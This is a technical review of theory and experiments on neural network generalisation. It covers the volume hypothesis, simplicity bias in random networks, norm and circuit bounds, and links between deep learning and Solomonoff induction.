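*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that random solutions generalise under certain conditions. The proof assumes that a narrow "teacher" network produced the labels and that the weights of the wider network being trained come from a finite set of values.

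Suppose a random wide network has probability p of computing the teacher's function. A function whose true error exceeds ε agrees with n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn). On average, then, the bad functions that survive the data have a total prior probability below e^(−εn). All surviving functions together have at least p, because the teacher's function always fits. The expected share of bad functions among the solutions is therefore at most

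e^(−εn)/p.

This becomes small once n exceeds ln(1/p)/ε. Pakman and colleagues make the same argument by counting draws. Guess and Check needs at most about 1/p draws on average, so it behaves like a learner that chooses from only about 1/p functions, however many the network can express.

We still need to show that p is not too small. A network with W units per layer can copy a teacher with w units per layer if w of its units in each layer have the right connections to each other and receive no input from the rest. That fixes about wW weights in each layer. The weights into the other W − w units can take any values, because nothing those units compute reaches the output. If each weight takes one of q equally likely values, including zero, and the network has D layers, then ln(1/p) is at most about wWD ln q.

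For example, take W = 1,000, w = 10, D = 5 and q = 3. Copying the teacher fixes about 50,000 of the five million weights, so ln(1/p) is about 55,000. Around 550,000 examples are then enough to make nearly all solutions at least 90% accurate. Counting every weight instead would raise that figure to 55 million.

This proof fails for continuous weights, because a random weight has zero probability of being exactly zero. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, fix this by letting every weight vary within a small range around its required value and bounding how much the resulting deviations grow from layer to layer. For a teacher with d layers, they prove that a random solution's error rate is at most of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, where an error is an output that differs from the truth by more than a chosen tolerance. They prove similar results for classification.

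They also let an adversary change some of the training labels, which the random network must still fit. The proof adds small spikes to the teacher's function to fit the wrong labels, but it doesn't assume that random networks do the same. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is of the order of that share times W. With 1,000 units per layer and 1% wrong labels, the bound is about 10, ignoring constants. The error is a probability, so it can't exceed 1 anyway, and the bound gives no information about it.

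These theorems show that random solutions can generalise in a network that could also memorise the data. They do not explain why larger networks often generalise better, because the bounds get worse as W grows. They also rely on an assumption about the world, that a small network can produce or closely approximate the true labels. Without this assumption, the volume of solutions does not guarantee generalisation.

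### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

With a fixed amount of data, making a network wider can even remove the advantage of random solutions. Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied matrix factorisation, in which a model fills in the hidden entries of a matrix by writing it as a product of several others. They proved that Guess and Check gets worse as width increases and falls to chance in the limit, where gradient descent does better. Guess and Check also provably improves with depth, and succeeds in the limit.

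Products of random matrices, with no nonlinear units, show why. Suppose the true matrix has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. If the top row is 1, 2 and the bottom row starts with 3, the hidden entry must be 6. When the matrices being multiplied are very wide, each entry of their product is a sum of many random terms, and the entries behave like independent Gaussian numbers. Keeping only the products that match 1, 2 and 3 therefore leaves the fourth entry as random as before. In a product of many random matrices of fixed width, one direction grows exponentially faster than the others. This makes the product close to rank one, so matching three entries almost determines the fourth.

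This doesn't contradict the theorem about narrow teachers, which guarantees good solutions at a given width only when there is enough data. It also doesn't imply that wide image networks do no better than chance under random sampling. In the matrix problem, knowing one entry of a wide random product doesn't help predict the others, but similar images produce similar outputs even in an infinitely wide network. This is why the Gaussian process in the MNIST experiment could reach an error of 1.61%.

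The benefit of depth depends on the task too. A product of many matrices tends to be close to rank one, which helps only if the true matrix is also close to low rank. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, adding layers made random solutions worse.

### Is the volume hypothesis just simplicity bias?

Pakman and colleagues object that volume explains little by itself. Which solutions generalise well depends on the correct labels for new inputs as well as on the training set. Suppose someone reversed the correct labels of all unseen images in a two-class problem. The same weight settings would fit the training data and fill the same volume, but those that had been 95% accurate on those images would now be 5% accurate. Good solutions therefore fill most of the volume only when the functions that random weights tend to produce match the task. On this view, the volume hypothesis follows from simplicity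 bias, the tendency of random weights to compute simple functions, on tasks with simple answers.

The objection is right about the explanation, but the hypothesis still includes a claim that simplicity bias does not. Random weights could strongly favour simple functions while gradient descent favoured even simpler ones, or was unaffected by that preference. Testing that claim requires comparing trained solutions with random ones. So far, such comparisons show that random solutions usually generalise far better than chance, and that in most networks with tens of thousands of weights or more, well-tuned gradient descent generalises better still. The largest training set in a direct comparison had a few thousand examples, so nobody knows how much of the gap remains at the scale of modern networks.

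## Are randomly chosen networks biased towards simple functions?

Random solutions generalise on simple tasks only if random weights tend to compute simple functions. Researchers can check whether they do by drawing weights at random, without training, and counting how often each function appears. These counts estimate the function prior P(f).

### Counting functions of seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network small enough that its possible functions can be counted. It takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. Its two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units can compute almost any such function. There are 2^7 = 128 combinations of inputs, so a function is a list of 128 outputs, and there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly compute ten billion different functions.

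Instead, some functions came up again and again. The team ranked the functions by how often they appeared in up to ten billion draws. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, under which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank r:

P = 1/(r × 128 ln 2).

This formula has no adjustable constants and gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the hundredth most common about 0.011%. Gaussian and uniform weights of various widths produced almost the same curve. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, and the top 2^64 functions, fewer than one in 10^19 of the total, share half the probability. But ten billion draws can't measure probabilities far below one in ten billion, so most of that range is extrapolation.

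The common functions were also simple. To measure complexity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string, with the inputs in ascending binary order, and applied a Lempel-Ziv algorithm. This algorithm is related to ZIP compression and counts the distinct patterns needed to build a string. For example, the function that returns its last input gives the string 0101…, which needs very few patterns, whereas a list of coin flips needs many. In a sample of 100 million draws, every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. A function's probability was also related to the size of its smallest Boolean formula and to how often changing the input changes the output. The result therefore doesn't depend on one measure of complexity, although the team left open which measure best captures the regularity of real data.

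The Zipf curve depends on the number of possible functions, not on the number of weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore expect P(f) to change little once a network is large enough to express every function. This would explain why adding weights need not cause overfitting.

### Where the bound comes from

Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this pattern because of a result that Dingle, Camargo and Louis published in 2018. It concerns any map from inputs to outputs, such as the map from weights to functions, and limits how probable a complex output can be when the inputs are random:

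P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and the constants a and b depend on the map but not on f. With a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound holds because a probable output has a short description. Anyone who knows the map can, in principle, compute the probability of every output and give the more probable ones shorter code words. An output with probability P(f) then needs a code word of about log₂ 1/P(f) bits. A program that contains a description of the map and this code word can print f, so the shortest program for f is at most about log₂ 1/P(f) + c bits long, where the constant c is the length of the map's description. Rearranging gives P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c), where K(f) is now the true Kolmogorov complexity.

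The bound is informative only if the map's description is much shorter than K(f). This is doubtful for functions of seven inputs, because their outputs fit into 128 bits, or 16 typed characters. In most programming languages, a description of the network would be longer than that, so the theorem would rule out nothing. K(f) is also uncomputable in general, so experimenters use the Lempel-Ziv measure instead. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (2019) that the proof covers only true Kolmogorov complexity at large enough values, and that theorists don't fully understand why the bound works so well for small systems and computable measures.

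The bound also leaves open whether the map favours any outputs. A map that made all 2^128 functions equally likely would satisfy it, because hardly any function needs much more than 128 bits to describe. The theorem implies that any function a network strongly favours must be simple, but experiments or a different proof are needed to show that the network favours any.

### From the prior to a guarantee for images

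Functions on images are too large to count this way, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(f) with the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks. On ten MNIST images, its probabilities agreed closely with the frequencies from ten million random draws of a finite network. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the labellings that a random convolutional network was more likely to produce were simpler. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images with a differently labelled point nearby.

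They then used the prior to bound the test error. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all n training labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error ε of random solutions satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln 1/P(S) + ln(2n/δ))/(n − 1).

This bound is related to the Occam bound, but it uses the total prior probability of all the functions that fit the training data instead of the probability of one. The table compares it with the error rates of trained networks, in per cent. The networks were trained on 10,000 images to tell the first five classes from the last five, so random guessing gets 50% wrong.

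| Images | Convolutional: error, bound | Fully connected: error, bound |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3, 13.4 | 3.1, 16.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7.1, 17.5 | 7.0, 18.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.0, 48.5 | 34.1, 51.8 |

For the convolutional network on MNIST, a bound of 13.4% implies that random weights fit all 10,000 labels with a probability of roughly 10^−620, compared with about 10^−3,010 for coin flips. The bound also passes the random-label test, because it rose with the true error as the team corrupted more labels. On CIFAR-10 it is barely better than guessing for one network and worse for the other. The bound applies to trained networks only if training amounts to sampling from the prior's posterior, which is at best approximately true.

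### A proof for the simplest network

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved, without using algorithmic information theory, that one very small network, the perceptron, is biased towards simple functions. A perceptron has a single layer, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and returns 1 if the sum is above zero. The one they studied has no bias term (a constant added to the sum).

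Let T be the number of inputs, out of the 2^d possible, for which the perceptron returns 1. The theorem is that T takes each value from 0 to 2^d − 1 with equal probability, 2^−d. It holds for any weight distribution that is unchanged by flipping the sign of any weight, such as the usual Gaussian.

The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and then chooses their signs. All 2^d choices of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different value of T. For example, with two weights of sizes 1 and 2, the number of inputs that give a sum above zero, T, is 3 if both weights are positive, 2 if only the first is negative, 1 if only the second is negative, and 0 if both are negative.

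For seven-bit inputs, the function that always returns 0 has a probability of 1/128. The seven functions that return 1 for a single input share another 1/128. Far more functions return 1 for about half of the inputs, but all those with the same T (the number of inputs for which a function returns 1) also share only 1/128. If the outputs were coin flips instead, T would lie between 47 and 81 more than 99% of the time. The perceptron therefore favours individual functions with low entropy, meaning those that give nearly all inputs the same output.

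A function with low entropy has a fairly short formula, because one can describe it by listing its few exceptions. The reverse is not true, since the function 0101… is very simple but has the highest possible entropy. Mingard and colleagues found by sampling that, among functions with the same T, the simpler ones were often more common. This additional preference for simplicity was weaker for uniform weights than for Gaussian ones, whereas the theorem covers both kinds of weights.

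They also proved that, in infinitely wide networks, each additional ReLU layer strengthens the preference for low entropy. This is not obviously an advantage, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is simple but useless. The preference can help only if training data easily override it. Wenzel and colleagues were suspicious of the Gaussian prior partly because random ResNets showed a similar preference.

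### Weakening the bias on purpose

This evidence doesn't settle whether simplicity bias causes generalisation. A better test would be to change the bias and see whether generalisation changes too. But changing the width of the weight distribution has little effect on the bias in ReLU networks, because scaling a layer's weights mostly leaves the predicted class unchanged.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) got around this by using tanh units, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. In a deep tanh network with small weights, similar inputs produce similar outputs. With large enough weights, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, which physicists call the chaotic regime. An earlier version, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), shows that the simplicity bias disappears when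 width, depth and weight variance are all infinite, because each output is then an independent coin flip and all functions are equally likely.

The experiments used ten-layer networks with seven inputs. The parameter σ_w sets the standard deviation of the random weights. At σ_w = 1 the prior was very close to that of a ReLU network, and at σ_w = 8 it was much less biased. For target functions of varying complexity, the team trained 1,000 networks at each setting on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they made no training errors. They then tested the networks on the other 64.

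On simple targets, the networks with σ_w = 8 made far more errors than those with σ_w = 1. This difference shrank as the targets became more complex, and both kinds of network did badly on the most complex ones. An unbiased learner, which picks at random from the 2^64 functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any target. The networks with σ_w = 1 usually learned functions simpler than the target, while those with σ_w = 8 usually learned functions more complex than the target.

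The networks with σ_w = 8 failed even though they still had a strong simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is 2^−128, so each of the simplest functions still appears only about once in 30 trillion draws. A simplicity bias has to be strong enough to offset the huge number of complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so if the probability of each one falls as 2^−K, a random network is about equally likely to have any complexity. The team found an almost flat distribution of this kind at σ_w = 1. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 128 are together about 4,000 times as probable as functions of complexity 8.

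Raising σ_w could also hurt because training then starts from a more complex function, and gradient descent may not get far from it. Two further results suggest that the prior itself matters. In the first, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the trained networks without simulating training. They multiplied the prior probability of each complexity level by the chance that a function at that level fits n random examples. This chance is (1 − ε)^n for a function with error rate ε, and they averaged it over the five most accurate functions at each level. The predictions matched the main trends in the trained networks at both settings.

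In the second, they discarded all functions above a chosen complexity limit. With 100 training inputs, the unbiased learner now beat chance, as long as the limit was not far above the target's complexity. Its error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity and rose steadily as the limit was raised. The error of networks with σ_w = 1 hardly changed as the limit was raised, so they got most of the benefit of the right limit without anyone needing to know the target's complexity.

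The evidence on images is less direct. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also generalised worse as σ_w or the number of layers increased, and random networks with larger weights produced more complex labellings. When the team corrupted a quarter or half of the MNIST training labels, the more strongly biased networks lost much of their advantage. The team could not make the bias much stronger than in ordinary networks, so these experiments don't show whether a stronger bias would be better or worse.

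Mingard (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, reports that the prior follows Zipf's law across many architectures and data sets, and proves that such a prior is necessary for efficient learning. If the probabilities fall more slowly than Zipf's law, some error on new data is unavoidable, and if they fall faster, the learner underfits many targets.

### Which functions count as simple?

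The bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be improbable. The 2023 version of the Occam's razor paper gives an example with five inputs. The string 0011, repeated eight times, is the function that returns the second-to-last input. The string 1001, repeated eight times, returns 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal. Both are simple by the Lempel-Ziv measure, and networks trained on 16 of the 32 possible input combinations learned the first function well. The second is harder for a network because it requires comparing two inputs instead of copying one. It did not appear once in 100 million random draws, and trained networks generalised less well on it.

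Parity is a more extreme case. It depends on whether the number of 1s in the input is odd or even, so changing any single input changes the output. With five inputs, trained networks did worse than chance on parity. This makes sense if they tend to give similar input patterns the same label, since a pattern's nearest neighbours always have the opposite parity. With seven inputs and 100 training examples, the networks did learn both parity and the comparison of two inputs, so enough data can overcome a poor prior.

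Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, every learner gets half of the unseen inputs wrong, so a learner that does better than chance on some targets must do worse than chance on others. Most of the targets are highly complex, so a network can do well on the simple ones while doing only very slightly worse than chance on each of the rest.

Mingard's thesis describes the preferred functions more specifically for a simplified network with discrete weights. These networks correspond exactly to Boolean formulas in disjunctive normal form, which list the cases in which the output is 1. The prior exponentially favours functions with short formulas, and the length of the shortest formula corresponds to the smallest weight norm that can compute the function. Weight decay therefore strengthens the simplicity bias in these networks, and it improved generalisation significantly. Formula length also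 explains why parity is hard. A very short program can compute parity, but the formula for seven inputs has to list 64 separate cases.

So "simple" here means simple for a particular kind of network. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) argues similarly that the Lempel-Ziv prior shouldn't be treated as a stand-in for Solomonoff's universal prior, because any predictor favours short descriptions in some language.

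### Other architectures

Untrained language models show a similar bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used GPT-2 models with random weights to generate sequences of ten binary symbols. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition. Only four of the 1,024 possible sequences have a complexity of 1 or 2, but the untrained models generated low-complexity sequences exponentially more often than complex ones. The bias was even stronger in trained GPT-2 models. The test covers only repetition, so a model that tends to repeat its recent symbols would pass it without favouring short programs in general.

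Goldblum and colleagues tested trained GPT-3 models using a broader measure of complexity. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest expression that produces it. The probability a model gave to a sequence fell exponentially with this length. Larger GPT-3 models gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller models did. Training on human text could account for this result, so it is weaker evidence about networks with random weights.

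The preferred complexity also depends on the design of the network. Teney and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks with random weights do not compute random functions. Pakman and colleagues summarise the work as showing that nearly all of weight space gives functions of a complexity typical of the architecture, which is often low but need not be. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports that Teney's team traced the bias to components such as activation functions, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation. In 2025 the same team designed activation functions that make a network favour complex functions. These networks, like the chaotic tanh networks, show that simplicity bias is a property of common designs rather than of weight space in general.

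### When the bias hurts

A preference for simple functions is harmful when a simple rule, known as a shortcut, fits the training data but is wrong elsewhere. If most training photographs of cows show grass, for example, a network can learn to recognise grass instead of cows. Held-out images from the same source would not expose the problem, because the shortcut works on them too. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem that has resisted engineers for decades is probably a shortcut. It uses small networks, which can learn only simple rules, to detect such solutions.

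The bias can also hurt even when the source of the data doesn't change. Paren cites Shah and colleagues, who found in 2020 that networks may rely entirely on the simplest feature even when it predicts the label less well than a more complex one. To study this with precise control, Paren built data sets from parities. The label depends on whether the number of 1s among half of the input bits is odd, and the network must learn which half. Longer strings make the rule harder to learn, and flipping some of the labels makes it less reliable. Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks.

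Without label noise, both the MLPs and the transformers learned a 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the possible strings. Many less regular functions fit the same examples, so the bias helped here. With noisy labels, the MLPs often memorised the errors, while the transformers were more likely to find the underlying rule. But the transformers had more trouble with long parities, even when those parities predicted the label well.

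Another experiment tested whether networks would learn a reliable rule when easier but less reliable ones were available. Each example contained five short parities that matched the label 60% of the time, and a sixth that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, both MLPs and transformers fitted about 99.9% of the training labels but mostly failed to use the sixth parity when it was ten or more bits long. When every batch contained new examples, so that memorising was impossible, the MLPs improved, but the transformers often did worse.

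Paren attributes the transformers' failures to a stronger simplicity bias, but slow optimisation explains at least some of them. On an 18-bit parity with 80,000 examples, a transformer got about half its training labels wrong after 10,000 steps but learned the rule perfectly with 100,000 steps. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs, and only they used dropout and weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

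The parity results also separate two meanings of simplicity. A program for the rule only has to specify which bits count, so going from 16 to 22 bits adds about six bits to its length. A learner that ranked functions by program length alone would need only a handful of extra examples, but the MLPs needed about ten times as many.

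## How close does deep learning come to Solomonoff induction?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner that considers every possible computer program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can run it, but it comes with a guarantee that no practical method has. Some researchers suspect that deep learning works because it roughly approximates this learner. Theorists have proved parts of that claim, but mostly for random weights or the best possible weights, which may differ from those that gradient descent finds.

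### Predicting with every program at once

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence of 0s and 1s. Take a universal computer, which can run any program, and feed it a program made of coin flips. Let M(x) be the probability that its output begins with the sequence x. After seeing x, the learner predicts a 1 with probability M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. (Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1.)

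A particular program of L bits is drawn with probability 2^−L, so each extra bit halves its weight. This weighting, called the Solomonoff prior, gives a high probability to sequences that a short program can print.

M is also a weighted average of predictors, which is where the guarantee comes from. If predictor i has weight wᵢ and gives the whole sequence probability pᵢ(x), then M(x) is at least wᵢpᵢ(x). Taking logarithms gives

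log₂ 1/M(x) ≤ log₂ 1/pᵢ(x) + log₂ 1/wᵢ.

The left-hand side is the learner's total log loss. A prediction of 50% adds one bit to it, and a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing. If a 100-bit program computes some predictor, Solomonoff's learner loses at most about 100 bits more than that predictor over the whole sequence. Over a million predictions, that averages 0.0001 bits each. The bound holds for every computable predictor and every sequence, so it requires no assumption about where the data come from.

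An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows why no computer can achieve this. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, so after a million steps it is at least a million bits behind a program that prints the sequence, which loses nothing. Tom Sterkenburg points out in the chapter *Solomonoff induction* that the same argument applies to every computable approximation, such as one that limits how long each program may run. Neural networks are computable, so they can have at most a weaker guarantee.

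### Weights in place of programs

In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) derives a weaker guarantee of this kind. The argument starts with programs of a fixed length T, all equally likely. If a program uses only its first C bits, the other T − C bits can take any values, so 2^(T−C) of the 2^T programs do the same thing. This counting favours short programs without an added preference for them. With T = 1,000, a 20-bit program has 2^980 versions and a 50-bit program has 2^950, which makes the shorter one about a billion times as likely.

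The next step makes the learner computable by limiting each program's running time and memory. The learner's total loss is then at most that of any program that runs within the limits, plus that program's length. This bound is useful only if some fast program predicts the data well. Bushnaq takes it as an observed fact that such programs exist for many real problems, but doesn't claim to know why.

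Weights then replace programs. The prior is uniform over a box in weight space. Pick any weights w\* in the box, and let V be the share of the box where the network gives nearly the same probabilities as it does at w\*, to within ε bits on every possible input. Over N examples, a Bayesian learner's total loss is at most

loss of w\* + log₂ 1/V + Nε.

So log₂ 1/V takes the place of program length. If the matching weights fill 2^−1000 of the box, log₂ 1/V is 1,000 bits. The learning coefficient describes a similar volume, but that volume depends on the average loss over a single source of data. log₂ 1/V should be larger than the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory, because matching w\* on every input is a stricter condition than matching it on average, although Bushnaq guesses that it tends to be smaller.

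The proof does not assume that all the examples come from the same source, so the bound still applies if a network learns from outdoor photographs and then classifies indoor ones. But the bound limits only the total loss. If it is 1,000 bits, a learner could lose very little on the outdoor photographs and then lose most of the 1,000 bits on the first indoor ones.

### Do short programs fill a large volume?

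This bound holds for any function with adjustable parameters, including a polynomial, so it does not by itself connect networks with programs. Bushnaq states two conjectures that would connect them. The first is that a learner over programs does about as well as a learner over networks, apart from a fixed penalty for describing the architecture. This is plausible, because a program can simulate a network. The second is that a learner over networks does about as well as a learner over programs, apart from a fixed penalty for building a computer inside the network. The analogy with Solomonoff induction depends on the second conjecture, which Bushnaq thinks is likely false for arbitrary architectures.

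Experiments on random networks, such as those of Mingard and colleagues, show that functions occupying a large volume of parameter space are simple, but Solomonoff's guarantee depends on the converse, that every simple function occupies a large volume. If a simple function f has a small volume, a learner may incur far more than K(f) bits of loss before it settles on f.

A simple function can still be improbable. The five-input function that compares the last two inputs never appeared in 100 million random draws. Its probability is probably below 2^−25, so specifying it takes 25 bits or more. Under a uniform prior, specifying any function of five inputs would take 32 bits.

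An ordinary feedforward network also cannot run arbitrary programs. It passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot repeat a step until some condition is met, and its memory is limited. Recurrent networks, which reuse the same layers, can imitate a universal computer within limits on time and memory. So can transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering.

Bushnaq originally expected this ability to be enough for the conjecture that networks can stand in for programs, but the conjecture turned out to be hard to prove for transformers. A network that simulates a short program has many weights it does not need, and these must not disturb the computation, whatever their values. Bushnaq's attempts kept multiplying the program length by a factor greater than 1. If that factor were 2, a 100-bit program would take 200 bits, so the guaranteed share of weight space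 would shrink from 2^−100 to 2^−200.

An earlier sketch of the argument, *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, made the stronger claim that Bayesian learning with recurrent networks is equivalent to Solomonoff induction over programs of bounded length, running time and memory. A commenter on the sketch objected that the textbook way of moving from a list of programs to continuous weights approximates each basin by its curvature, which fails at degenerate minima. The later bound avoids this by using the volume directly.

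Even a complete proof would cover only Bayesian learning. The forum comment *some afaik-open problems relating to bridging parametrized bayes* calls Bayesian learning a completely different algorithm from gradient descent, which can only make local moves. The difference matters for tasks such as parity, which has a very short program but was hard for Paren's networks to learn.

### Small norms and short programs

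Musat proves a closer connection with programs, using the norm of the weights instead of their volume. His network is a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers again and again and adds one position to its memory each time. It can therefore run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size. For a function f that always returns an answer, the smallest weights that compute it satisfy

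min Σ|wᵢ|^p / δ^p ~ K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. With p = 2, the sum is the squared norm that weight decay penalises.

Each nonzero weight has magnitude at least δ, so it adds at least 1 to the left-hand side. The proof therefore reduces to counting nonzero weights, and it has two parts.

Musat turns a network into a program by removing the units that have no incoming weights and listing the k nonzero weights that remain. The location of each weight takes about log₂ k bits, and everything else takes a number of bits proportional to k. The list and a fixed simulator together make a program of about k log₂ k bits, or roughly 10,000 bits for 1,000 weights. A function that needs a long program therefore cannot have a small norm.

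To turn a program into a network, he stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights. Choosing k cells in a b × b grid can encode an n-bit program if there are at least 2^n ways to choose them. With a large enough grid, each chosen cell carries almost log₂ n bits, so about n/log₂ n weights of size δ are enough. A small circuit reads the grid cell by cell and copies the program into memory, where a simulated universal computer runs it. For long programs, these additional parts need comparatively few weights.

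The two sides of the formula converge slowly. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 nonzero weights, but the grid in Musat's proof uses about 375,000.

The result also depends on the fixed step δ. It holds for every p from 1 upwards because no nonzero weight can be smaller than δ, so all of these norms roughly count weights. If weights could be arbitrarily small, a small squared norm would no longer imply a small number of weights. For example, splitting a weight of 1 into 100 parallel weights of 0.01 leaves their total unchanged but reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 0.01. Real training is close to this case, because it uses number formats that can represent values extremely close to zero.

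Musat derives an error bound similar to the Occam bound. If a network fits n training examples perfectly and its penalised sum is k in units of δ^p, its error on new data is at most about (k log₂ k)/n, ignoring smaller terms. For k = 1,000 and 100,000 examples, that is about 10%. Musat also concludes that minimising the loss plus a scaled norm compresses very complex data about as well as the MAP estimate under the Solomonoff prior, provided the scale grows with the logarithm of the number of bits in the best compression.

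Both the theorem and the compression result concern the smallest possible norm, and Musat does not discuss whether training finds it. No algorithm can always find the smallest-norm network that prints a given string, because we could then use its norm to estimate roughly how long the shortest program for that string is, which is uncomputable in general.

Musat thinks independently drawn weights are unlikely to reproduce the Solomonoff prior, because they almost never have a small norm in large networks that produce any output. He leaves open whether priors that rarely produce small norms could still give a sensible distribution over programs.

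We also can't define a prior that falls exponentially with the smallest norm, because the probabilities would add up to infinity. The number of functions with a smallest norm of about k (in the same units) grows roughly like k^k, faster than any fixed base raised to the power k.

### Circuits and formulas

Most networks are not looped, so program length is the wrong measure for them. Two other results relate norms to circuit size and formula length.

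Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, compares residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output, with circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. For many functions, the number of gates needed to approximate the function to within ε grows as ε^−γ as ε shrinks. A larger γ means the function is harder to approximate.

When γ is above 2, the average of many functions is at most a constant factor more complex than the functions themselves. About 1/ε² randomly sampled terms are enough to approximate the average with an error of ε, and using rough approximations for most of these samples keeps the total complexity low. The functions with at most a given complexity therefore form an almost convex set. Minimising over a convex set is usually much easier than searching through circuits one by one, and no known method of finding the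 smallest circuit is much better than brute force.

Language models appear to be in this range. Earlier measurements found that their error falls with the amount of data N as N^−0.095. Under Jacot's formula N^(−2/(2+γ)), γ is then about 19. (Jacot gives 18.)

Jacot's norm sums the absolute values of the weights, each multiplied by roughly how strongly it affects the output. If the total is R, random pruning can remove all but about R²/ε² connections while changing the output by no more than ε. The remaining network can be turned into a circuit of about that size. To go from circuits to networks, Jacot combines circuits of increasing accuracy into a single residual network.

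Converting a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates, so minimising Jacot's norm guarantees only a circuit with at most the square of the smallest possible number of gates. If 1,000 gates are enough, the guarantee allows a million. The norm also penalises functions that change abruptly, even if a small circuit computes them. Ordinary weight decay penalises squared weights rather than this norm, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that it is not yet clear whether practical optimisers minimise Jacot's norm.

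*Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact result for the simplified networks in Mingard's thesis: the smallest norm matches the shortest formula in disjunctive normal form. These networks have two layers and weights of −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit checks for one case in the formula, such as "the first input is 1 and the third is 0". The connection also held in training, where weight decay favoured short formulas and improved generalisation.

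The three measures can disagree enormously. The table shows how they rate the parity of 20 inputs.

| Network | What a small norm implies | Size for 20-bit parity |
|---|---|---|
| Looped transformer (Musat) | A short program | A few instructions, however many inputs there are |
| Residual network (Jacot) | A small circuit, up to squaring | At most 76 gates |
| Two layers, weights −1, 0 or 1 (Mingard and colleagues) | A short formula | 524,288 cases with 20 inputs each |

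A program can reuse the same instructions for every input, while a circuit needs new gates for each one. Jacot expects small circuits to be nearly as good as short programs for learning, except when a short program has to run for much longer than its length. The two-layer formula cannot build on intermediate results, so it has to list every case. Small norms therefore favour different functions in different architectures.

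### Which language?

The Solomonoff prior has a similar problem, because program length depends on the programming language. Any universal computer can run another's programs through a translator, so the lengths of their shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant. For a pair of computers chosen in advance, this constant becomes negligible as the data grow. But for any particular sequence, someone can design a computer that prints it with a one-bit command.

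Sterkenburg concludes that saying a network approximates Solomonoff induction is meaningless unless one also specifies the programming language. For any computable predictor, one can design a universal computer that runs that predictor first. A version of Solomonoff induction that used this computer and had time for only one program would be identical to the predictor, so even a terrible learner would count as an approximation if the language were left open.

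Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity makes Solomonoff's learner reliable. The guarantee requires only that every predictor have some positive weight. Feeding the computer flips of a biased coin would produce the same family of priors, even though a long program could then be more likely than a short one. He thinks asking which data a network's inductive bias suits is more useful.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (2025) describes a search for activation functions suited to particular tasks. For images, the best ones were almost identical to the standard ReLU and GELU functions. For tabular data, regression, data with shortcuts and the arithmetic tasks used to study grokking, functions that biased the network towards greater complexity did better. The usual simplicity bias therefore seems to be one particular bias that happens to suit images.

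### Induction from what is already known

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language, and build this dependence into the theory. They give the universal computer access to a store q that contains all the information available to the learner, which might be a snapshot of the web. Simplicity then depends on how short a program can be when it can look things up in q. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is long even when compressed, but a learner with web access can fetch it with one short command.

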